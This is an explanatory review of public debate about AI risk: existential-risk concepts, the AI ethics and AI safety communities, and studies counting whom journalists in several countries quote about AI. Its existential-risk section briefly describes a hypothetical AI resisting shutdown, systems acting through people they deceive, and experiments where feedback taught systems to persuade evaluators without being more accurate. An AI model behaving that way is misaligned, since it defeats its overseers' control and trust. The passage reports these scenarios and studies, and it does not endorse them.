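# Who speaks for AI risk in public: experts, ethicists and science-fiction imagery

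## What is the argument about AI risk, and who takes part in it?

AI risk is a loose term for the harm that artificial intelligence already does and the harm it might do later, from forged photographs to human extinction. People who study it disagree about which dangers are real, which deserve money and attention first, and who is competent to judge. Newspapers, parliaments and ethics journals therefore have to choose whose account to rely on.

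### From present harms to existential risk

Present harms are the damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and job loss. One example is deepfakes, which are generated pictures or recordings of things that never happened. Someone can use an image generator to turn an ordinary photograph of a woman into a sexual picture of her without her consent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit in Britain, counts such images among the well-documented harms, along with AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail. Nobody has good figures for how common these harms are.

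In the debate about AI, existential risk means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term originally covered more than AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) applied it to any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and his examples included nuclear war and engineered viruses as well as AI. In his AI example, someone tells a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills that person by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device.

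A disaster from which humanity could recover does not count as an existential risk, however terrible it is; Bostrom excludes even a world war fought with conventional weapons. The term does cover a future in which people survive with no hope of recovery, so "extinction risk" is narrower. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, still thought "extinction risk" was sometimes the better term, because "existential risk" is jargon. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to lost potential for "desirable future development", which involves a judgement about which futures are worth having.

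We can't calculate a rate of human extinction from past cases, because there are none. Bostrom therefore bases the probability on the best judgement available at the time. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people then feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. On this approach, estimates of risk depend heavily on whose judgement people consult.

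The dangers attributed to AI range from forged photographs to the conversion of the solar system, with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons in between. Which of them to include in an assessment is a choice. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left those four subjects to other assessments. Arguments about the largest dangers usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires "all or almost all cognitive tasks", so two people who disagree about how near AGI is may be using different definitions.

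### The argument for existential risk

Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says openly that his heart is on the safety side, sets out the argument in steps in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Engineers could in principle build a machine far better than people at whatever it takes to gain control of events, since it would be odd if evolution had produced the best possible brain. They might do so fairly soon. The machine's goal may differ from what its makers wanted, because the objective they wrote down was an imperfect stand-in for the real one, and high intelligence does not by itself make a goal humane (philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis). A system can also reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom's calculating machine would resist being switched off for that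 reason alone. It need not hate anyone or be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities, including deception, purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Häggström adds that the machine does not need a robot body either, because a system that only produces text could act through people it deceives or persuades.

Researchers have produced the mismatch on a small scale. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

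Experts disagree about whether failures like the missed coin could lead to catastrophe. Some find human extinction plausible. Others hold that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Häggström grants that the claim about goals is not proven, but thinks the support for it is too strong to ignore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the event in dispute, loss of control, as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. The definition covers both people releasing such a system on purpose and AI systems gradually gaining economic and political influence.

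### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities study the risks of AI. AI safety researchers work mainly on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. AI ethics researchers work mainly on fairness, accountability, rights and power in the use of AI.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned these worries into engineering tasks, such as stopping a system from exploiting loopholes in its reward, or finding ways for people to supervise work too complex for them to check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has strongly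 influenced the field. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) report in *Studying People to Study AI* that critics blame these ties for making AI safety homogeneous and closed to outsiders.

AI ethics grew out of applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers tend to attribute a system's failures to the institutions around it. If a hiring program ranked women lower, they would ask whose past decisions supplied the data and where a rejected applicant could appeal. A safety researcher would be more likely to ask what objective the program was actually optimising.

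The two communities also publish in different places. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers from both. For AI ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, which contained 1,775 papers. AI safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They included preprints because much new safety work appears as preprints and blog posts. Words such as "injustice" and "facial recognition" appeared only in the ethics papers, and talk of catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. Both sides worry about systems whose decisions nobody can explain, but ethics researchers want explanations that the affected person can act on, while safety researchers want to look inside the model to monitor and control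 it.

Some people belong to both communities. Kasirzadeh holds posts at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, and the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI draws researchers from each. But the two groups seldom write papers together. According to Roytburg and Miller, the ethics side objects that talk of remote catastrophe takes money, talent and attention away from people already suffering harm, while the engineering side objects that calls for justice are often too vague to build into a system.

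Commentators often say that AI ethics deals with "near-term" issues and AI safety with "long-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that this conflates four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An algorithm in use today, for example, might entrench an inequality for generations, so an existing technology can have long-term effects. The labels also lead to misreadings. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was imminent.

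Häggström's objection to the label "long-term" is simpler. The most respected analysis of 2020 put its median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and it is confusing to call something "long-term" when leading experts think it may happen this decade. The essay *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) criticises nearly every label. "Near-term" makes people who study discrimination sound short-sighted, though discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side when some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI are on the other, and "safety" is odd if it leaves out people injured by biased systems. The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" describe what people work on and where they publish well enough, but they don't reliably show what any one researcher believes.

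### Deep learning and the authority of its pioneers

Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on data. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. It turns an input, such as a sentence, into an answer through a series of simple calculations, layer by layer. In training, a program measures how far the answer is from the desired one, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows. As Bengio and colleagues note, its developers cannot fully predict or control its behaviour. This is one reason a wrong goal might go unnoticed.

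Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are the best known of the researchers who made the method work. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. When one of them calls the technology dangerous, it is hard to dismiss the warning as ignorance. Public bodies have also relied on their standing. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which has an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and Hinton is one of its senior advisers. The economist Daron Acemoglu is another, and his expertise is relevant because forecasting what AI will do to a society takes more than knowledge of how networks learn.

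### Four ways of speaking for a risk

Someone can speak for a risk by being quoted in the news. In journalism research, a source is a person or organization that a news item quotes or relies on, so a company whose press release fills half an article is a source even if no employee gives an interview. People can also sign a public statement, such as the open letters of 2023. Unlike a quoted source, a signatory chooses the moment and accepts words that others wrote. Scholars may also cite a person's work, either to agree with it or to refute it. A novel or film can depict a danger so vividly that people picture it whenever the subject comes up, even if no expert has spoken about it.

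Researchers study all four with content analysis. They choose a body of texts, write rules for sorting them into categories, have coders apply the rules to each text, and count the texts in each category. They then check whether separate coders put the same texts in the same categories. A common measure of this is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If coders agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

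Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show how much can depend on this step. They had a language model score papers from 1 to 4 on how directly each engaged with the other community and how far it combined the concerns of both, then scored 272 papers themselves. Their agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was only 0.48 on the first scale and 0.38 on the second. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive. The later figures are less reassuring than they look because the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

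Counting news sources shows who appears, how often and in which outlets, but not why the reporter called them or who declined to talk. The list of signatories to a public statement provides data on professions and employers, but people sign for different reasons, and the list omits those who refused. A citation count does not separate admirers from critics, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded whether each paper in a subset endorsed, qualified, contested or merely described a given risk. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorships instead of citations. For fiction, coders can record whether the machine has a body, whether it hates people and whether it wins, but these records do not show what audiences took from the story.

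### Frames and imaginaries

Counting names misses how a text presents the danger. To frame an issue is to select and stress parts of it in a way that suggests a particular problem and remedy. The political scientist Robert Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that frames typically define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a treatment, though a single text may do only some of this. Two articles about the same new chatbot could be accurate in every sentence and still frame it differently. One might present it as a step towards machines that nobody can stop, and suggest a halt to development. The other might present it as a company's way of profiting from biased data, and suggest audits and lawsuits. Entman lists sources and stereotyped images among the things that convey a frame, so the choice of expert and the choice of a glowing-eyed robot for the illustration can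 both help frame the danger.

The best-known demonstration of framing, which Entman retells, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safer response as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when they described the same response as letting 400 people die. Entman warned against assuming that every frame has such an effect, because readers have their own ideas and a frame that researchers find in a text may not influence them. Showing that a frame changes minds takes an experiment or a survey. Entman also criticised coders who count positive and negative remarks without giving a headline more weight than a passing phrase in the last paragraph.

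A sociotechnical imaginary is a widely shared picture of a future made by technology, and it guides institutions in the present. Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future* that the idea began in 2009 with national projects in science and technology and broadened in 2015, when Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, redefined it. She described imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", as quoted in the review *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang Hyun Kim eds Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017) from the British Society for Literature and Science.

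The word "desirable" fits awkwardly with machines that exterminate their makers, but scholars have also applied the concept to societies that refuse a technology. Research described by the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard traces how Austria came to imagine itself as a country free of certain technologies, in disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food, and then used that self-image to judge later inventions. A shared dread of hostile machines might guide institutions in a similar way if it became as stable and as public as Austria's self-image.

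## Whom do journalists quote about AI?

Researchers have counted the sources in British, American, Canadian and German news about AI. People from companies are usually the most common, followed by scientists, and a few names recur. The companies' lead varies widely. Business and science were level in German newspapers by one method of counting, while two thirds of the people quoted in the New York Times worked in the technology industry.

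### Counts in British, American and Canadian news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. A person quoted several times in an article was counted as one source. A follow-up from the same institute, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), reported that 33% of those sources came from industry and 17% were academics. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. The subject matter probably explains part of the gap. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, and a reporter covering a product launch will naturally quote the company.

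These details come from *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, an Oxford Internet Institute press release about the study. It gives the 33% as a share of articles, which is different from a share of sources, because a third of all sources could be spread across almost every article or concentrated in a few.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, found 2,485 articles that mentioned artificial intelligence in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, more than half of them in the New York Times. They drew a sample of 399, in proportion to each paper's output in each year, and coders noted every kind of source in each article. Business people appeared in 64.7% of the articles, scientists in 29.1%, and experts from outside science, such as ethicists, in 23.6%. The shares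 add up to more than 100% because one article could contain several kinds of source. An article with four executives counts the same as an article with a passing remark from one. Scientific institutions supplied sources more often between 2009 and 2012 than later, but the sample has only a handful of articles from each of those years.

*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) reports how often Canadian newspapers named particular people in their AI coverage from 2012 to 2021. The study was part of an international project called Shaping AI. Yoshua Bengio's name came up nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, came up more often. Among critics, the newspapers named the physicist Stephen Hawking most often, with 71 mentions.

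A name count includes articles that mention Bengio's laboratory without quoting him, so it doesn't show how often journalists interviewed him or what he said. Dandurand and colleagues class Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the experts who used their interviews to advocate the development of AI, which may well be right for the decade they studied. Both men have since warned the public about AI catastrophe, so mentions of the same name in different years can reflect quite different messages.

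Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, looked separately at quotes and mentions in New York Times articles from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The rest came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Of the people it mentioned, 61% worked in the industry and only 3.5% belonged to civil society organisations. Barakat does not give the number of articles or people behind these percentages, so it is hard to judge how much one busy month of company news could have shifted them. She is also an open critic of the industry's influence on the press. Still, even with a modest error in the 67% figure, most of the people quoted would be from the industry.

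### Academics with company ties

Some of the best-known AI academics also work for companies, so they may not be the counterweight to companies that they appear to be. Brennen and colleagues investigated this by starting with academics rather than articles. They searched Google Scholar, where researchers keep public profiles of their work, for people with a university email address who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a specialty. They took the 150 most cited in the UK and the 150 most cited in the US, and searched for their names in 34 British and 80 American news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019. They excluded Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but died in 1954. They also dropped a scholar with unreliable data, leaving 149 in the UK group.

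A few scholars received most of the mentions. The ten most mentioned in each country received 76.9% of the mentions in the UK and 70.0% in the US, but less than a tenth of the academic citations. 92 of the UK scholars and 84 of the US scholars were never mentioned. Twelve people across both countries had more than 30 mentions. Nine of them had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers.

Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how often other academics cited a scholar and how often the news mentioned them. This shows that citations are a poor guide to which leading academics appear in the news. It may not hold for academics in general, because everyone in the sample was already among the most cited people in the country. Citations are also a rough measure of standing in AI, because some of the scholars were physicists who use AI methods and belong to collaborations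 of hundreds or thousands, where every member may get credit for every paper.

Industry affiliation was a much better guide. Brennen and colleagues counted a scholar as affiliated if he or she clearly had paid employment at a for-profit company, and ignored ties to small start-ups. By this definition 16% of the scholars had an industry affiliation, and they took 64.8% of the mentions. To see what this means per head, imagine 100 scholars and 100 mentions:

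- The 16 affiliated scholars share 64.8 mentions, which is 4.05 each.
- The other 84 share 35.2 mentions, which is 0.419 each.
- 4.05 / 0.419 ≈ 9.7.

An affiliated scholar had 9.4 times as many mentions as an unaffiliated one, based on the exact headcount (49 of 299). The ratio was about 8.4 in the UK and 10.7 in the US.

Brennen and colleagues emphasise much larger figures, of 34.6 times as many mentions in the UK and 20.6 times as many in the US. These come from a negative binomial regression, a statistical method for counts that are very unevenly spread, as when most people have no mentions and a few have a great many. The regression estimates the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated scholars who are alike in citations, length of career, gender and field.

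Adjusting for career length can widen the gap in mentions between company and university researchers. In the UK results, each extra year since a scholar's first publication multiplied the expected number of mentions by 1.07. Suppose a hypothetical company researcher ten years into a career has 30 mentions and a hypothetical university researcher thirty years into one has 3, a ratio of 10. Twenty extra years multiply expected mentions by 1.07²⁰, or about 3.9, so a similar university researcher only ten years into a career would be expected to have about 0.8. At the same career stage, the ratio is therefore about 39. Brennen and colleagues don't report whether the affiliated scholars in their sample had shorter careers. Adjusting for field could also widen the gap, since UK scholars from outside computer science had about 4.8 times as many mentions as otherwise similar computer scientists.

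The estimates are also very uncertain. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 108 times in the UK and about 9 to 48 times in the US. Only 20 UK scholars had an industry affiliation, so two or three famous people could change the result a lot. The data support a large gap, but they don't establish its exact size.

We also don't know which way the influence runs. Companies may get their researchers into the news, or they may hire researchers who are already famous. One British journalist complained to Brennen and colleagues that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. The two explanations are harder to separate because Brennen and colleagues recorded whether a scholar had a company job in 2019 but counted mentions going back to 1980, so coverage from before a professor joined a company still counts as coverage of an affiliated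 scholar. The two groups also aren't cleanly separated. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has a university email address on his Google Scholar profile.

### Builders, researchers and evaluators in German newspapers

An employer is a crude guide to what someone knows. A university can employ a person who trains language models and a person who studies how pupils use them, and a company can employ a salesman. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, therefore tried to sort speakers by their expertise as well. They divided most of the specialists into three types:

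- Performative experts can build AI applications, though they may be unable to explain in detail how the systems work. An example is Blake Lemoine, a software engineer who worked on a Google chatbot.
- Epistemic experts study how the technology works and what its limits are. An example is Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt. A company researcher can belong here too.
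- Evaluating experts judge the consequences. They include lawyers, ethicists, psychologists and social scientists, such as Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford.

Lüders and colleagues also had a small category for people who follow the subject closely and report on it, such as technology columnists. They had separate categories for politicians and for "people concerned", who talk about AI from everyday experience, such as a comedian who writes jokes with ChatGPT. A playwright who has long explored artificial relatives on stage could count as a specialist.

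They applied this scheme to 905 articles about text-generating AI, such as ChatGPT, in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Software identified the personal names, and the researchers kept only the people quoted directly or indirectly on language models. This left 1,247 speaker appearances in 689 articles. Musk had 33 and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had 32. But 715 people appeared only once, so the range of speakers was much wider than in the British and American study of academics. The 145 people who appeared more than once, 17% of the total, still accounted for about 43% of the appearances.

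Counted by employer, business had 375 appearances and science had 372, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. But Lüders and colleagues identified 54 appearances by scientists whose research depended on an organisation with its own interests, such as a company laboratory. Moving these scientists, 4% of the speakers, from science to business gives business 429 appearances and science 318, which is a statistically significant lead. The researchers treat this result with caution because they could not confirm that all 54 worked for profit-making organisations.

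Performative experts were the largest specialist group, with 301 appearances, about 41% of the specialist total. Evaluating experts appeared 182 times and epistemic experts 150 times. About four in five of the performative experts came from AI or software companies, while nearly all the epistemic experts came from science. Half of the evaluating experts were scientists, and the rest included the novelist John Grisham and Ramona Pop of the German consumer federation. Lüders and colleagues conclude that the coverage lacked independent assessments of how the technology works.

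The coding makes this conclusion less secure. Lüders and colleagues illustrate their method with a quote from Altman, who warned that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but good enough to give a misleading impression of greatness. They code him as an expert in development because he runs a company that develops AI, although in the quote he is judging the technology and says nothing about how to build it. Some of the builders' lead therefore repeats the earlier finding that many speakers came from companies. Agreement between coders on the type of expert was also below the usual standard for firm conclusions, and the sample leaves out two of Germany's most influential dailies, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*.

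The mix of speakers changed over the period. At first newspapers mostly quoted people who had tried the chatbots but had no special knowledge of them. In April 2023, just after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, performative experts rose to 35% of speakers and evaluating experts to 18%. From July to September, evaluating experts were the largest group of specialists. Lüders and colleagues know of no event that would explain the summer change. They wonder whether ethical questions get more room when nobody has to make an urgent decision.

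Business people were still the largest group by employer that summer. This is consistent with the evaluators' lead because about half of the business people were speaking as users of the new tools. For example, a manager describing how her staff write emails with ChatGPT would count as a business source but not as a builder.

### Why the counts differ

The figures look further apart than they are, because the researchers counted different things.

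| Count | Coverage | Unit | From business | From science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, AI in general | Unique source | 33% | 17% |
| Chuan and colleagues | Five US newspapers, 2009–2018, AI in general | Article containing such a source | 64.7% | 29.1% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024, AI in general | Person quoted | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% |
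| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022–April 2024, text-generating AI | Speaker appearance | 30% | 30% |

If ten articles each quote the same chief executive and a different professor, business sources appear in 100% of the articles and make up 50% of speaker appearances. If each person counts only once across the sample, business supplies one of eleven sources, or 9%. All three figures are correct, but the share of unique sources doesn't show how often the executive is quoted, and the share of articles leaves out the professors quoted alongside him.

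The American 64.7% and the British 33% are therefore a poor basis for concluding that American papers depend twice as heavily on business. The British and German figures are more comparable. The business share is nearly the same, at 33% in Britain and 30% in Germany, but the science share is 17% in Britain and 30% in Germany. If German coverage looks more balanced, it is mainly because scientists had a larger share, at the expense of groups other than business.

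That difference may be due to the country or to the subject. The German study covers only text-generating AI, whose arrival set off arguments about homework, authorship and truth that gave reporters reasons to call a professor. The 2018 British coverage was full of product launches. The studies differ in both period and subject, so these counts can't separate the effects of the two.

It also matters whether an article treats a person as its subject or as a commentator. A story about a lawsuit against a technology company will mention people from that company regardless of whom the reporter tends to quote. In Barakat's data, people from the industry account for 61% of mentions in the Times and 67% of quotes. Because the paper chooses whom to quote, this suggests that their share is not just a result of the Times writing about the industry. The gap is small, though, and the subjects of news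 stories also get quoted.

The counts are also of little use for AI risk in particular, because nearly all of them cover AI in general, where business news is the largest part. Of the 399 articles that Chuan and colleagues coded, 143 were mainly about business and the economy and only 34 were mainly about threats. They do not break down the sources for those 34. Reporters writing about human extinction may call quite different people from reporters writing about a new phone. The German figures for April 2023 are weak evidence that the sources change when danger is the news, because they cover only one month in one country.

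None of these counts reaches 2025 or 2026 either, even those published in 2026. The German study stops in April 2024, and *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers articles from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Using these counts to describe today's news assumes that journalists' habits have not changed.

### Why reporters return to the same people

Brennen and colleagues interviewed 17 technology journalists in Britain about how they work. One estimated that at least one email mentioning AI arrived from press offices every day. Some strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match the resources of a large technology company, so a busy reporter is more likely to have easy access to a company's researcher than to an equally qualified one at a university.

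Journalists on deadline favour people who have already been useful, because finding a new source takes time and the new source may turn out to be dull or impossible to understand. One of the journalists admitted that a broadcaster who knows somebody with "a plausible manner" tends to stick with them for too long. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had readership targets, which pushed them back to subjects and people that had drawn a crowd before. Who gets quoted therefore depends partly on skill at being interviewed, and even a brilliant researcher may be unable to give a short answer before the deadline.

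Some of the journalists also said they reused quotes from other articles or press releases, which a tabloid reporter described as close to stealing. One interview can produce a dozen mentions this way, and each mention makes the next reporter more likely to come across the same name. Mention counts therefore exaggerate how often reporters interviewed the people they quoted. Brennen and colleagues set their news database to remove similar articles, but a quote reused in a rewritten article would probably still have been counted.

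Many reporters have no training in AI, which makes well-known sources more attractive, because a reporter who can't judge a technical claim can still recognize a prestigious job. Dandurand and colleagues argue that in Canada the same computer scientists ran publicly funded laboratories, worked for companies such as Meta, and held positions in the bodies that distribute research money. An article could introduce such a person only as a professor, without telling readers that he or she also spoke for a network with an interest in AI's success.

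Labels can also make some experts seem more central than others. Barakat found that the New York Times used "AI experts" for people in the industry, while one article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". She argues that because industry people are never called "inside experts", their position looks normal and the professor's looks like an exception. "Outside" could also be a compliment, since it marks the professor as independent of the company in the story. Barakat adds that academics and campaigners tended to appear as sceptics whatever they had said. She gives examples but no count, so we can't tell how common these practices are.

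Some academics have their own reasons for talking to reporters. Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford, told Brennen and colleagues that he had come to see commenting on AI as part of his role. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she wanted to correct myths. Other scholars may be reluctant to speak to the media.

### Who is missing?

Only 18 of the 300 most cited scholars in the study of leading academics were women (6%), and they received 6.7% of the mentions. On these figures, reporters reproduced the imbalance among highly cited researchers without making it worse. But the ten women in the UK received 1.4% of British mentions, while the eight in the US received 11.4% of American ones. In the American regression, a woman had about four times as many mentions as a comparable man. With only eight women, one or two well-known names could produce that result, so it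 does not show that the American press favours women.

Brennen and colleagues point out that women lead many of the research groups that study AI's effects on society. A reporter who wanted to quote more women could therefore find them by asking different questions, such as how a system affects the people who have to live with it. At least one British outlet had begun recording the gender of its sources so that its journalists would notice their own habits in choosing whom to quote.

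Social scientists are scarcer in some countries' coverage than in others. Dandurand and colleagues call them "conspicuous in their absence" from Canadian coverage. The German papers quoted people who study AI's consequences. Scientists made 92 of the appearances by evaluating experts, although that number includes lawyers and ethicists as well as social scientists. In the American newspapers of 2009 to 2018, experts from outside science appeared in nearly a quarter of articles. The Canadian finding probably understates how often AI news in general quotes social scientists, and it predates the arrival of chatbots in classrooms and offices.

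Civil society has a weaker position. Its charities, campaign groups and consumer bodies often speak for the people an AI system has harmed, but they supplied only 3.5% of the people mentioned in the New York Times sample. In Germany, representatives of non-profit organisations made 21 of the 182 appearances by evaluating experts. Barakat describes an article that attributed a warning to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them. A study that counts named people will miss those groups, so their absence is partly a result of how reporters refer to them. But an unnamed group also can't build the reputation that leads reporters to contact it again.

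Politicians made up only 12% of the speakers in the German coverage, though they were far more prominent in coverage of climate change and COVID-19. Lüders and colleagues suggest that politicians may have been unsure who was responsible for regulating chatbots, and that newspapers still treated them as a novelty to play with.

### The case for asking the builders

A Canadian journalist told the Shaping AI team that the best person to talk about AI is "the one who is actually making it". People who train a model do know things about it that no outsider does, and a reporter who avoided them would get basic facts wrong. Lüders and colleagues ask whether the presence of industry people biases the debate or merely reflects where the expertise is.

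Coverage of other technologies suggests that a technology can be commercially important without company people leading the coverage. Companies have a stake in stem cells, cloning, infectious diseases, nanotechnology and biotechnology, yet scientists are typically the most common speakers in news about the first three and feature prominently in coverage of the other two. Business has a more central role in coverage of carbon capture. Lüders and colleagues think that economic actors come forward once people expect a technology to make or lose serious money, as people do with AI.

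Builders' knowledge also has limits. An engineer may be the best person to explain why a chatbot invents a reference, but know no more than anyone else about how it will affect school exams or the labour market. The argument for asking builders therefore applies only to questions about the technology itself. A researcher who has watched pupils use the system is a better source on its effects in schools. The German typology is useful because it separates these two kinds of knowledge.

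People who build AI also have a stake in what they say about it, and there is some evidence that this affects the news. Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers, including university researchers who were developing it. The comparison doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, because a reporter who already plans a positive article may not look for a critic.

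The same articles were mostly cautious and dealt more with present uses than with grand visions of the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023 that also found more critical coverage than people had assumed. By contrast, Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. Nielsen also reports that computer scientists in private companies complain of relentlessly negative coverage and an obsession with "killer robots". A newspaper can quote mostly company people and still annoy the companies, because the reporter chooses which remarks to print and what to put next to them.

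When a story reports a claim about what a system can do, it helps to also quote someone who understands the technology and has no stake in the product. Epistemic experts without company ties fit that description, but the German papers quoted builders about twice as often as epistemic experts of any kind. A critic who knows only the social effects can't tell a reader whether the company's test results are sound.

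## Who has warned the public of AI catastrophe since 2014?

Counts of news sources show little about who warns of catastrophe, so this section follows the warners through the essays, speeches and open letters that made them known. In 2014 and 2015 the most famous were a physicist, two technology billionaires and a philosopher. By 2023 they included two of the three pioneers of deep learning and the heads of three leading AI companies. Trade unions, religious groups and employees of those companies had joined them by 2026.

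### Famous outsiders, 2014 and 2015

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in the *Independent* in May 2014, while the science-fiction film *Transcendence* was in cinemas. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the danger. Stephen Hawking, the best-known physicist alive, was the only author the newspaper named in the headline. Two of his co-authors, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, were also physicists, and the fourth author, Stuart Russell, was a professor of computer science at Berkeley who had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

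Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That October, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told a symposium at MIT that AI might be the "biggest existential threat", as Kedmey reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). Musk compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon he summons. He also said he was increasingly inclined to want regulatory oversight, according to *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where he was an adviser.

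Hawking repeated his warning in December. When a reporter asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, he replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Bill Gates followed in January 2015, in a Reddit question-and-answer session. He thought machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and would become a concern a few decades later. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* quotes him agreeing with Musk and saying he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

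None of these three men had made his name in AI research. Hawking was known as a scientist, and Gates had built a software company. Musk claimed some inside knowledge because he had invested in Vicarious, an AI start-up, to keep an eye on the technology. He said the leading AI companies were taking great steps to ensure safety. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) reports that its reporter asked Vicarious about this and learned that the company was doing nothing about superintelligence.

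The reporter had chosen his interviewees for their work in machine learning, not because they had already dismissed the danger. He concluded that genuine AI researchers were not worried. His interviewees included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Yoshua Bengio. In the magazine's March issue, under the headline *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Bengio said his colleagues did worry about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He thought it might drive away investors and students, and that somebody who believed the claims might attack researchers. Bengio later became one of the most prominent people making such claims.

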